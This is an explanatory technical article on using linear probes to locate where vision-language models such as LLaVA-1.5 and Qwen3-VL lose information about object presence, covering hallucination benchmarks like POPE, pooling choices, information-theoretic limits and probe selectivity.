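# Probing for object presence from the vision encoder through the projector to the language model

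## What happens to an image between the vision encoder and the answer?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text and produces text, such as a caption, a summary of a scanned page, or an answer to a question about a photograph. These models sometimes mention an object that is not in the image, or answer "Yes" when a user asks whether it is there. Researchers call this well-documented fault object hallucination. They disagree about its cause, partly because these models consist of several networks in sequence and the error could enter at any of them.

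Probes can help find where a model loses information about an object. A probe is a small classifier that takes the network's internal values at one stage, such as the output of layer 12, and predicts whether the object is in the image. If a probe does well at one stage and another does badly at the next, the information may have been lost between them. Choosing where to place probes requires knowing the route an image takes through the model.

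### One question through LLaVA-1.5-7B

Suppose a user gives LLaVA-1.5-7B a photograph and asks "Is there a dog in the image?" Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced this model in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. It is small and old by the standards of 2026, but researchers keep probing it because its weights are public and its design is about as simple as these models get, with a vision encoder followed by a projector and then a language model.

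The vision encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. It takes the photograph at 336 × 336 pixels and divides it into a 24 × 24 grid of 576 patches. These pass through 24 layers of attention, the operation by which each position in a sequence gathers information from other positions. The encoder outputs one vector of 1,024 numbers per patch. It does not receive the question, so it produces the same 576 vectors whether the user asks about a dog or a teapot. *Imp* (2024), a paper on compact models for mobile devices, notes that LLaVA-1.5's developers kept the encoder frozen through both stages of training, so if CLIP had not learned to represent some kind of object, LLaVA's training could not teach it to.

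By the last encoder layer, some information about the dog may be in patches that don't show the dog. Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of spreading in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, using scatter plots instead of photographs. They ran a model on two plots and copied the vectors at the data points' positions from one run into the other. At the first encoder layer, this changed the model's answer every time. In deeper layers it changed the answer less often, and copying the whole layer was more effective than copying only the vectors at the data points or only the vectors elsewhere. A probe that reads only the dog's patches could therefore miss some of the encoder's information about the dog.

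The projector converts the encoder's vectors into inputs for the language model. In LLaVA-1.5 it has two layers with a nonlinear function between them, and about 21 million parameters. It handles each patch separately, turning 1,024 numbers into 4,096, the width of the language model's word vectors. *Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) classes this as a "feature-preserving" connector because the number of patches stays at 576. The term refers only to the patch count, and a network can still map two different inputs to the same output, however wide the output is. The first LLaVA, described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), used a single matrix.

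The 576 projected vectors, or image tokens, enter the language model in one sequence with the tokens of the question. The language model, Vicuna-7B, has 32 layers, and in each layer a position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The usual prompt puts the image before the question, so the image tokens receive no information from the question. The model can therefore combine the image with a question about a dog only at the text positions.

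The answer depends on the final position of the prompt, the last token. Its state after the last layer, once rescaled, is a vector *h* of 4,096 numbers. The language-model head multiplies *h* by a matrix with one row for each entry in the vocabulary. The score for "Yes" is the dot product of *h* with the "Yes" row, *w*(Yes) · *h*, and likewise for "No". The model answers "Yes" when

(*w*(Yes) − *w*(No)) · *h* > 0

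or, strictly, when in addition no other word outscores both. So the model's answer is itself a linear classification of *h*, along a direction that training has fixed. A linear probe on the same vector is a linear classification too, except that the experimenter fits the direction afresh to separate images with a dog from images without one.

Some models use a projector that shrinks the encoder's output. In *BLIP-2*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) used a Q-Former, in which 32 learned query vectors gather information from all patches by attention. Its output has 32 × 768 numbers, roughly a tenth of the 257 × 1,024 from the CLIP encoder they compare it with, and they describe the Q-Former as an information bottleneck.

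Newer models mostly keep the three parts: vision encoder, projector and language model. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) studied five recent models with fewer than four billion parameters, all built this way. One of them, Qwen3-VL, has four projectors, which feed the language model from layers 6, 12, 18 and 24 of the encoder, so "before the projector" can refer to any of four places in that model.

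### Hallucinations, misses and the POPE test

If the model answers "Yes" to the dog question when the photograph has no dog, the error is an object hallucination. If it answers "No" when there is a dog, the error is a miss. Papers do not always separate the two, and a single accuracy figure hides the difference. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked LLaVA-1.5-7B about objects in 500 images of a kind used in its training, and in copies where a black patch covered the object. Its overall accuracy was 72.2%, but it correctly answered "Yes" for 95.4% of the originals and "No" for only 49.0% of the copies, so most of its errors were hallucinations.

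The standard test for this fault is POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation). "Probing" here means asking the model questions, and POPE uses no classifiers. Li, Du and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. They took 500 photographs from MSCOCO, a large collection in which annotators have labelled everyday objects, and wrote six questions for each of the form "Is there a … in the image?" Three ask about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. They did this three times, choosing the absent objects once at random and twice with a preference for ones likely to mislead a model, which gives three sets of 3,000 questions. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes a larger version that repeats the process on two more image collections, for 27,000 questions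 in total.

Half of the correct answers are "Yes", so a model that ignored the image would score 50%. Early models did little better. The original LLaVA answered "Yes" to between 95% and 99% of the questions, depending on the set, and its accuracy ran from 51% to 54%. Liu and colleagues attributed this to a shortage of yes-or-no questions in its training data. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall and POPE's main metric, was 67 to 69, but a model that always answers "Yes" gets 66.7. LLaVA-1.5-7B has F1 scores of 87.3, 86.1 and 84.2 on the three sets, which is a real improvement but still leaves many errors to explain.

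Not every test set keeps POPE's even split between present and absent objects. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) uses POPE but also adds its own set, drawn from the Pascal VOC photograph collection, with one present and three absent objects per image. A model could reach 75% accuracy on that set by answering "No" every time.

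Li, Du and colleagues tested whether yes-or-no answers about objects match what a model writes freely, using two models whose answers did not lean too heavily toward either "Yes" or "No". MiniGPT-4 answered "No" for 1,445 objects and mentioned 5 of them in its captions; InstructBLIP answered "No" for 1,303 and mentioned none. A "No" is good evidence that the object will stay out of the caption. A false "Yes" is weaker evidence that the object will appear there, since captions leave out most of what is in a picture.

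### Four places to look for the fault

Take a photograph with no dog in it, for which LLaVA answers "Yes". There are four candidate explanations:

- The encoder never registered whether a dog was present. Its 576 vectors for this image, which perhaps shows a sheep at the far end of a field, look much like its vectors for images with a dog.
- The encoder's vectors did separate the two cases, and the projector discarded the difference.
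- The difference reached the language model, and the later layers lost it, either by overwriting it or by never moving it from the image tokens to the last token.
- The difference survived all the way to the last token's final state, and the model did not use it.

Each explanation predicts a different curve for probe accuracy on held-out images, plotted against the stage that supplies the probe's input. The table gives the rough shape of each curve for images the model gets wrong. "Low" means near 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

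| Explanation | Encoder output | Projector output | Last token, final layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encoder never registered it | low | low | low |
| Projector discarded it | high | low | low |
| Later layers lost it | high | high | low |
| It survived and the model did not use it | high | high | high |

Real curves will be messier. On a full test set, where the model gets most questions right, the easy images dilute all four patterns. Faults can also occur together or differ from one image to the next.

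The top row relies on a mathematical fact that, with the question held fixed, no later stage can contain more information about the image than the encoder's output. A probe's accuracy can still rise after the encoder, because later layers may rearrange the information into a form that a simple classifier can pick up. When Theodoridis and colleagues tested for a pedestrian 50 metres from the camera, probe accuracy in Ovis2.5 (after correction for chance) rose by 32% between the first and last layers of the language model. Accuracy that starts low and then climbs is therefore evidence that the encoder recorded something about the object.

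Inside the language model, probe accuracy needs to be tracked across layers separately for the last token and the image tokens. Before the first layer, the last token's vector depends only on the final text token of the prompt, which is the same for every image, so a probe on it must start at chance. It can improve only as attention carries information over from the image tokens. A probe on the image tokens might get worse in later layers without harming the answer, if attention has already carried the information to the text tokens.

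The bottom row shows up as a probe-answer gap, meaning that the probe on the last token is more accurate than the model's own answers on the same images. The probe and the model's output head both classify the same vector linearly, so a gap here means either that the head's "Yes" minus "No" direction suits the task poorly or that the direction is fine but the cut-off is in the wrong place. A cut-off shifted towards "Yes" would produce many hallucinations and few misses, which is the pattern LLaVA-1.5-7B showed on the images with black patches. Theodoridis and colleagues call this kind of error a cognitive failure. They use "perceptual failure" for cases where the information never reaches the last layer in a form that a linear probe can find.

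Studies of the same family of models attribute object hallucination to different parts. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, gave LLaVA's language model a written list of the objects in place of the image. It then answered POPE's questions with more than 99% accuracy, and they concluded that the errors come from the encoder and from how the projector aligns image vectors with text. Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*, found that when LLaVA errs, its output probabilities are closer to the ones it produces with no image, and they attribute the errors to the language model's priors about words. Li, Zhou and colleagues attribute them to the head. The location matters because a fix for one fault may not correct another. Jing and colleagues retrain CLIP and the projector, Ren and colleagues push the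 output away from the model's text-only predictions, and Li, Zhou and colleagues retrain only the head.

Some of the conflict may come from mixing hallucinations with misses, where the model denies an object that is present. Jing and colleagues and Ren and colleagues ran much the same check on CLIP, comparing its vector for the image with its vector for a sentence that names the object, but drew opposite conclusions about the encoder. Ren and colleagues tested CLIP on the questions where LLaVA, in their words, "experiences hallucinations", and report 83.0% accuracy, 83.7% precision and 98.3% recall. If "Yes" counts as the positive answer, as it does in POPE, these figures are consistent only if about four in five of the questions name an object that is in the image. Most of LLaVA's errors on those questions would then be misses, and CLIP's good score would be weak evidence about hallucination.

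## How is a probe for object presence built at each stage?

A researcher draws an accuracy curve for dogs by training a new classifier at every stage of the model, using the same photographs and labels each time. The training is simple and quick. Most of the possible mistakes are in choosing the classifier's input.

### The steps

1. Choose an object and collect images labelled for whether it is there. Li, Zhou and colleagues chose dogs for their probes of LLaVA-1.5-7B and took 7,000 MSCOCO photographs, half of them with a dog.
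2. Run the frozen model on every image with the same question, such as "Is there a dog in the image?" None of its weights change.
3. Save the states after each encoder layer, after the projector and after each layer of the language model.
4. Reduce the states at one stage to a single vector *x* per image.
5. Standardise *x*: from each of its numbers, subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, both computed on the training images.
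6. Train the probe on the training images.
7. Choose settings by accuracy on separate validation images. Theodoridis and colleagues tried learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.5 and kept the best one at each layer.
8. Measure accuracy on held-out images that played no part in steps 5 to 7.
9. Repeat steps 4 to 8 at the next stage.

The held-out images in step 8 need careful selection. Theodoridis and colleagues rendered street scenes in CARLA, a driving simulator. For object presence, they trained the probe on eight simulated towns, validated it on a ninth and tested it on a tenth, so memorising a street could not help it. They ran the training ten times and averaged the results. Li, Zhou and colleagues tested on 177 images in which a black patch covers the dog. The right answer is always "absent", so a probe that leaned towards "absent" would do well whatever it had learned about dogs. The test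 therefore also needs images with visible dogs.

The probe itself is usually logistic regression. It computes a score from the standardised vector *x̃* and turns the score into a probability that the object is present:

*z* = *w* · *x̃* + *b*

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The vector *w* has one weight for each number in *x̃*, which means 1,024 weights at LLaVA-1.5's encoder and 4,096 after the projector. The probe predicts "present" when *p* is above 0.5, or equivalently when *z* is above 0. Training looks for the *w* and *b* that minimise

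*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ [ *y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*) ] + λ‖*w*‖²

over the *N* training images, where *y* is 1 if the object is there and 0 if not. If there is a dog and *p* is 0.9, the image adds about 0.11 to the sum; if *p* is 0.1, it adds 2.3. The last term penalises large weights, which discourages the probe from fitting accidents of the training set.

Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, used a probe of this form to look for workers and excavators on building sites inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Each object was present in about three-quarters of the 194 photographs, so a probe could have scored about 75% by always predicting "present". Zhou therefore weighted the loss so that both classes counted equally. Even with this weighting, a probe for excavators could do well by recognising the style of a single collection of construction-safety pictures, because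 all the photographs without an excavator came from that collection.

Standardising only shifts and rescales each number, so it cannot change whether a linear probe can separate the two classes. It does change how easily training finds the separation and, with the penalty term, which solution training favours. Theodoridis and colleagues standardised because the spread of the numbers differed substantially between layers, which might have made some layers look worse only because the probe was harder to fit there.

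### From hundreds of vectors to one

LLaVA-1.5's language model represents an image as 576 tokens of 4,096 numbers each at every layer. Storing all 32 layers at four bytes per number takes about 300 megabytes per image, or about 2 terabytes for 7,000 images. Researchers therefore compress the states before saving them, and the probe cannot use any information that the compression discards.

The most common method is to average the image tokens. A linear probe's score on the average equals the average of its scores on the individual patches, so a small object has little influence. At 30 metres, a pedestrian covered 49 × 92 pixels of Theodoridis and colleagues' 1920 × 1080 images, about 0.2% of the area. On a grid of 576 patches, that is roughly one patch, which contributes 1/576 of the average, unless attention in the encoder has already spread the evidence to other patches.

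Averaging also discards positions. Theodoridis and colleagues tested whether probes could tell which of a truck's blinkers was on. With plain averaging, accuracy in the encoder stayed close to chance. They then averaged the left and right parts of the image separately and concatenated the two vectors. For Ovis2.5 at 5 metres, this probe reached about 85% after correction for chance. The first test alone might have suggested that the encoder lacked this information. Position matters less for object presence than for blinkers, but pooling by region also helps with small objects, because each average covers fewer patches.

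A researcher can avoid pooling by classifying every patch separately. Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, did this with diagrams of labelled nodes and arrows, mainly in Qwen3-VL-8B, using one probe per layer for all image positions. Their initial probes scored almost perfectly on some patches by picking up colours in the patch without identifying the target node, so they added training diagrams without that node and a "target absent" class. The resulting maps showed that information about a single node was concentrated near that node, while information about counts was available almost everywhere in the later encoder layers, including the background.

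Yoshida and colleagues summarise each layer by its best position, which they pick using the test images, and this inflates the score. They had 200 test images per layout for a two-way question, so if 500 positions were independent and all performed at chance, the best would still score about 60%.

Inside the language model, the last token needs no pooling. Theodoridis and colleagues concatenated it with the average of the image tokens. The accuracy of a probe on this combined vector doesn't show which part it relied on, so the improvement they found inside Ovis2.5 for distant pedestrians could have come from the image tokens, the last token or both. Zhou averaged over all positions in each layer, so the last token is a tiny part of the probe's input.

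Another single position to probe is the last image token, the only image position that can draw on every patch, because it comes after all the others. *HALP* (2026) compares probes on the encoder's features, the last image token and the last token of the question. These probes predict whether the model is about to hallucinate rather than whether an object is present.

Attention pooling leaves it to training to decide which tokens count. The probe learns a vector *q*, gives token *i* the weight

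*a*ᵢ = exp(*q* · *v*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*q* · *v*ⱼ)

and uses the weighted sum Σ *a*ᵢ*v*ᵢ as its input. A single patch with a distant dog could then dominate the vector. The price is a probe with more capacity, which makes its success harder to interpret. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) describes a system for marking hallucinated passages that goes further. Its probes contain transformer layers that pass information between tokens, and their input is a learned mixture of all the language model's layers. This is reasonable for a detector, but it cannot locate a fault, because every layer contributes to the same score.

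A Q-Former outputs one vector per learned query, in a fixed order, and each query may specialise in something different. Averaging the vectors mixes their information. Concatenating them avoids this, but for BLIP-2 it produces a vector of 24,576 numbers, which again increases the probe's capacity.

### Which object is the probe looking for?

The dog probe of Li, Zhou and colleagues detects only dogs. Since the question is the same for every image, the probe needs no information about it, and the same design works at every stage from the encoder to the last token. That makes one probe per class the natural choice for an accuracy curve. However, MSCOCO labels 80 kinds of object, so covering POPE's questions could take up to 80 probes at each stage, some with few positive images.

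Some researchers cover many classes with one classifier instead. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) trained probes on LLaVA-NeXT with ImageNet, which assigns each photograph exactly one of 1,000 classes. Such a probe picks the single best label, so it cannot report that a photograph shows both a dog and a sofa. *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a linear probe on LLaVA that covers every object category, but its labels are the objects mentioned in LLaVA's own captions. The probe therefore predicts which objects LLaVA will mention, including hallucinated ones, rather than which objects are present.

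Another option is to train one probe for all objects on pairs of an image and a question. At the last token this needs no extra components, because the state there already depends on the question. Yoshida and colleagues trained a separate probe for each word of the question and found that accuracy usually rose sharply at the words naming the target. Some evidence also suggests that one direction can serve several objects. Theodoridis and colleagues found that, at the last token of the final layer, the directions of their pedestrian and traffic-barrel probes were more alike than those for unrelated concepts, although the similarity was much weaker in InternVL3.5.

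The same probe fails at the encoder output. The encoder produces the same vectors for all six of POPE's questions about a photograph, so a probe that receives only those vectors must give all six the same answer and scores exactly 50%, however much information the vectors contain about the objects. The same happens after the projector and at any image token that comes before the question. Putting the question before the image would let the image tokens carry information from it. The original LLaVA should handle this order, since *Visual Instruction Tuning* describes training in which the first question was placed randomly before or after the image.

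Suppose the researcher adds a vector *e* for the object's name to the probe's input. A linear probe then computes

*z* = *w* · *x* + *u* · *e* + *b*

and the name contributes the same amount for every image. It can only move the cut-off. If a dog photograph outscores a cat photograph when the name is "dog", it also outscores it when the name is "cat", so the probe cannot get all four combinations right. To do that, it has to multiply image and name together, for example with

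*z* = *x*ᵀ*M**e* + *b*

where *M* is a learned matrix. With 1,024 numbers per patch and 4,096 per word vector, *M* has about 4.2 million entries, compared with 1,024 weights for the dog probe. An accuracy curve that used this matrix before the question and a plain linear probe after it would be comparing two kinds of probe as well as two stages.

### CLIP's zero-shot test

Because CLIP's two networks learned to match images with captions, they come with a built-in rule for comparing images and names. For a "zero-shot" test, a researcher takes CLIP's vector *u* for the image and its vector *t* for a sentence that names the object, and computes the cosine similarity

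*s* = (*u* · *t*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*t*‖)

The test needs no training images and works for any object with a name. Ren and colleagues used the sentence "A photo of a [object]". Jing and colleagues used "There is a/an {object} in the image" and paired each photograph with one object that was in it and one that was not. Researchers can take the more similar of two sentences as CLIP's answer. Getting a yes-or-no answer from a single sentence requires a similarity cut-off, and raising it causes more misses but fewer false alarms.

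A linear probe fits a new direction to labelled examples, while the zero-shot test uses only the comparison CLIP learned in its original training. The zero-shot test can therefore miss an object that a probe would detect in the same network.

It also looks at vectors that LLaVA never receives. Besides the patches, CLIP's encoder has a position called the class token, which gathers information about the whole image. After the 24th and last layer, CLIP maps the class token's vector to the shorter *u* and compares that with the text. LLaVA-1.5 drops the class token and takes the 576 patch vectors from the 23rd layer. *Visual Instruction Tuning* reports that on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, LLaVA scored 90.92% with features from before the last layer and 89.96% with features from the last layer. The paper suggests that the last layer represents more about the image as a whole,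 while the one before it keeps more local detail. CLIP's training also doesn't directly optimize the last layer's patch outputs, since only the class token is compared with text.

The zero-shot score can thus overstate or understate what LLaVA has available, since the class token may hold a summary that is hard to recover from the patches, and the patches may hold details missing from the class token. Jing and colleagues found that LLaVA was more accurate on POPE than CLIP's zero-shot test. This suggests that the patch vectors contain evidence the zero-shot score leaves out, although LLaVA may also benefit from having learned which objects are common.

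For LLaVA-1.5, the first point on an accuracy curve should come from the 576 patch vectors after layer 23. A probe on layer 24 or on the class token measures CLIP, and its result applies to LLaVA only to the extent that those vectors hold the same information as the layer 23 patch vectors.

The term "encoder" can also be misleading. *VIB-Probe* (2026) describes MiniGPT-4 as a frozen BLIP-2 "visual encoder" plus a single linear projection, counting the Q-Former as part of the encoder. A probe at this encoder's output would come after the Q-Former has compressed the image to 32 vectors, so it could not show whether the compression lost anything. BLIP-2's own encoder outputs 257 vectors, 256 for the patches and one for the class token, so in that model the class token does reach the projector.

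### Models where the image enters more than once

In LLaVA-1.5, everything the language model gets from the image passes through one projector at one point. In Qwen3-VL, only one of the four projectors works that way. According to the Qwen team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the other three add features from earlier encoder levels to the image tokens in the first three layers of the language model. At the image positions, layer ℓ then produces

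*h*ₗ = Layerₗ(*h*ₗ₋₁) + *P*ₗ(*V*ₗ) for ℓ = 1, 2, 3

where *V*ₗ holds the features from one of the earlier encoder levels and *P*ₗ is the projector for that level.

Probe accuracy may therefore rise in the first few layers because new information has arrived from the encoder. In LLaVA-1.5, such a rise could only come from the language model rearranging information it already had. If a probe fails on the main projector's output, the language model may still have the evidence. Theodoridis and colleagues' charts for Qwen3-VL show only the projector that follows the final encoder layer, because the other three have no single place in the sequence.

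In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) tested which of these entries the answers depend on. They recoloured one object in a photograph from red to blue, fed the new version either to the main entry or to all the later ones, and asked what colour the object was. In Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B, recolouring at the main entry changed 65% to 74% of the answers, and recolouring at the later entries changed none. In the original DeepStack model, which inspired the Qwen design but uses its later entries for a higher-resolution view of the image, recolouring at the later entries changed 63% of the answers, compared with 5% at the main entry.

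So the final encoder layer is a decent stand-in for "the encoder output" in Qwen3-VL, at least for the colour of clearly visible objects, but it may be a worse one when the image is poor. On drawings of striped shapes, Du and colleagues gave the later entries of Qwen3-VL-32B the wrong stripe orientation. The model's answer switched to match the later entries 20% of the time when the main entry had a sharp image and 81% when it had a mildly blurred one. These tests measured colour and stripe orientation rather than object presence, but presence errors are also likely for small and blurry objects.

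For a model of this kind, a fair test of the encoder stage would pool each of the four sets of features separately and train one probe on the four pooled vectors joined together. Separate probes on each set would help find out which one encodes the object's presence. The joined vector is four times as long as any one of them, so its probe has more capacity than a probe on the final layer alone.

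## What does a probe's accuracy measure, and how does the probe's capacity change it?

Suppose a probe detects dogs with 85% accuracy at the encoder and 95% after the projector. The projector cannot have added information about the image, since everything it receives about the image comes from the encoder. Accuracy depends both on what the vectors contain and on how much of it a given type of classifier can extract after training on a given number of images.

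### Information about the image can only shrink

Let *Y* be the label, 1 if the photograph has a dog and 0 if not. The entropy of *Y* is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before anyone looks at the image:

*H*(*Y*) = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*)

If half of the photographs have a dog, this is exactly 1 bit. *H*(*Y* | *X*) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who has the model's vectors *X*. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

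*I*(*Y*; *X*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*)

It is 1 bit if the vectors settle the question for every image and 0 if they are no help at all.

The data-processing inequality holds that computing on data cannot increase this quantity. For any function *t*,

*I*(*Y*; *t*(*X*)) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *X*)

Anyone who has *X* can compute *t*(*X*), so *t*(*X*) contains no information that *X* lacks. In LLaVA-1.5, the projector's 576 outputs are a function of the encoder's 576 vectors, and with the question held fixed, the states at each layer of the language model are a function of the states at the previous layer. Mutual information about the dog therefore cannot increase from one stage to the next. For Qwen3-VL, the same holds only if *X* includes all four sets of encoder features.

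An accuracy curve that measured mutual information would therefore be flat or falling, and the first drop would mark the fault. But the curve would probably be flat almost everywhere. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) showed why in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, using BERT, a language model that many researchers had probed for knowledge of grammar. They proved that BERT's vectors for a sentence contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself. The proof assumes that no two sentences produce identical vectors, so that with unlimited computing power one could recover the words from the vectors.

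The same argument applies to photographs. Two different photographs almost never produce exactly the same 576 × 1,024 numbers in the encoder's output, so an ideal decoder could identify the photograph from those numbers and then determine whether it shows a dog. It could most likely do the same from the projector's output, and even from the 32 vectors of a Q-Former. By this measure, all these stages contain the full bit of information about whether a dog is present, even in a model that often hallucinates.

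### What a limited classifier can extract

Information that only an ideal decoder could use is no help to a language model with a fixed set of layers. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the problem with intercepted messages in code. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, but they are useless to a reader who cannot break the code. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a family *V* of predictors that the reader is allowed to use:

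*H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) = inf over *f* in *V* of E[ −log₂ *f*[*x*](*y*) ]

*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y* | ∅) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*)

Here *f*[*x*](*y*) is the probability that predictor *f* gives to the correct label *y* given *x*, E is the average over images, and "inf" is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can approach. ∅ means that the predictor receives no input. The second quantity is called V-information, and it equals mutual information if *V* contains every possible function.

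If *V* is the set of logistic regressions, *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) is the average loss of the best possible linear probe, excluding the penalty on large weights. A probe's held-out loss is therefore an estimate of *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*). A balanced yes/no label has 1 bit of entropy, so if the loss is 0.35 in natural logarithms, or about 0.5 bits, the linear V-information is at least roughly 0.5 bits. Jing and colleagues use this framework to test LLaVA's projector.

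V-information does not obey the data-processing inequality, so processing a vector can increase it. Similarly, decoding an enemy message adds nothing to its mutual information with the enemy's plans, but lets an ordinary reader learn much more about them. A network layer can do the same for a linear probe. Suppose half the images contain a dog, and one number *v* in the vector is +1 or −1, equally often, if there is a dog and 0 if there is none. The mutual information between *v* and the presence of a dog is 1 bit, but the linear V-information is zero. The best logistic regression on *v* gives every image a 50% probability of containing a dog, because any slope that lowers the loss on the +1 images raises it by more on the −1 images. If the next layer outputs the absolute value of *v*, which is 1 with a dog and 0 without, the linear V-information rises to 1 bit.

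*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but low usable information. A probe's accuracy can therefore rise without any increase in total information.

### Averages break the chain

Accuracy could rise from layer to layer even with probes of unlimited capacity, because most probes do not receive the whole state of a layer. The data-processing inequality applies to the full set of 576 vectors from one layer to the next. It doesn't apply to their averages, because the average at layer 12 depends on all the vectors at layer 11 and cannot be computed from layer 11's average alone.

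Suppose an image has only two patches, with values +1 and −1 if it contains a dog and 0 and 0 if it doesn't. The average is 0 either way, so it contains no information about the dog under any definition. If the next layer takes absolute values, the average becomes 1 with a dog and 0 without one, so it now contains information that was previously only in the individual patches. The last token is an extreme case of the same effect, because it starts with no information about the image and gains it through attention.

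Theodoridis and colleagues used probes on averaged vectors to detect truck blinkers. Accuracy stayed near chance throughout the encoder, then rose from roughly 55% to 95% for nearby trucks within one or two middle layers of the language model. The encoder's patches must already have contained the evidence, in an arrangement that averaging destroyed.

A drop in probe accuracy also doesn't always mean that information has been lost. For distant pedestrians and traffic barrels, probe accuracy in InternVL3.5 fell in the last few encoder layers and recovered a few layers into the language model. The full set of vectors must have kept the information throughout, because later layers could not have recovered it once it was lost. Theodoridis and colleagues suggest that the drop occurs because the model cuts large images into tiles. The encoder processes each tile separately, so information from different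 tiles is first combined in the language model.

### From accuracy to bits

Although low accuracy doesn't prove that information is missing, high accuracy does prove that it is there. For a balanced yes-or-no label and a probe with error rate *e*,

*I*(*Y*; *X*) ≥ 1 − *h*(*e*), where *h*(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*)

The derivation takes two steps. The probe's guess is a function of *X*, so by the data-processing inequality it contains no more information about the label than *X* does. Given the guess, the only remaining uncertainty about the label is whether the guess is wrong, and that uncertainty is at most *h*(*e*) bits.

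| Accuracy | Chance-corrected accuracy | Information in the vectors, at least |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 98% | 0.92 bits |
| 95% | 90% | 0.71 bits |
| 85% | 70% | 0.39 bits |
| 75% | 50% | 0.19 bits |
| 60% | 20% | 0.03 bits |

As a probe's accuracy drops, the amount of information it guarantees drops much faster. A probe that is right 85% of the time guarantees well under half of the bit that says whether the object is present. The guarantee also applies to earlier stages of the model. If a probe on LLaVA's last token reaches 95% accuracy in layer 32, then the encoder's output must have contained at least 0.71 bits about the object, however badly a probe at the encoder did.

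The third column gives minimums, so the difference between two of them doesn't measure how much information is lost. If accuracy is 95% before the projector and 85% after it, the minimums are 0.71 and 0.39 bits, but the true amount could still be the full bit in both places.

The formula also requires the true error rate, which a test set only estimates. Theodoridis and colleagues tested each presence probe on 100 images, 50 with the object and 50 without, and recomputed their charts using the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for each score. For a probe that classifies 95 of the 100 images correctly, that lower end is about 89%, which reduces the guarantee from 0.71 bits to about 0.49. They report that the overall patterns held after this correction.

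The middle column of the table rescales accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1. With observed accuracy *a*ₒ and chance accuracy *a*꜀, the formula is

*a*′ = (*a*ₒ − *a*꜀) / (1 − *a*꜀)

and *a*′ is 0 if the probe does worse than chance. Theodoridis and colleagues needed it because they also tested counting from zero to four, where a guess is right 20% of the time. For objects 10 metres away, the corrected counting accuracy in Ovis2.5 rose from 67.6% at layer 12 of the language model to 87.8% at layer 16. In raw terms these are about 74% and 90%, whereas a yes-or-no task with the same corrected scores would show about 84% and 94%, so raw figures would have made counting look harder by comparison.

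Both conversions depend on the proportion of images that contain the object. About three-quarters of Zhou's building-site photographs showed an excavator, so chance accuracy should be set at 75%, and a raw accuracy of 85% gives a corrected score of only 40%. The label's entropy is 0.81 bits instead of 1, so the guaranteed information drops from 0.39 bits to about 0.20.

### How much can the probe do by itself?

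A probe with hidden layers can fit patterns that a linear probe cannot, so its success is harder to credit to the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a well-known test for this problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language network, to predict each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "window" might count as a preposition in every sentence. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

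| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes have about the same accuracy on the real tags. The random tags show that the probe with 1,000 hidden units could have reached most of its score by memorising. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered accuracy on the real task, so the larger probe had far more capacity than the task required. Smaller training sets and penalties on large weights also helped in some settings. Dropout, which randomly switches off part of the input during training, was then the most popular way to restrain probes, but it mostly did not help.

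The same test can change which layer looks best. A linear probe for parts of speech was more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first layer (26.0) than on the second (31.4). Hewitt and Liang attribute this to the first layer being closer to the raw words, which makes it easier for a probe to recognise a word and memorise its usual tag. Differences of a point or two between layers in an accuracy curve could arise in a similar way.

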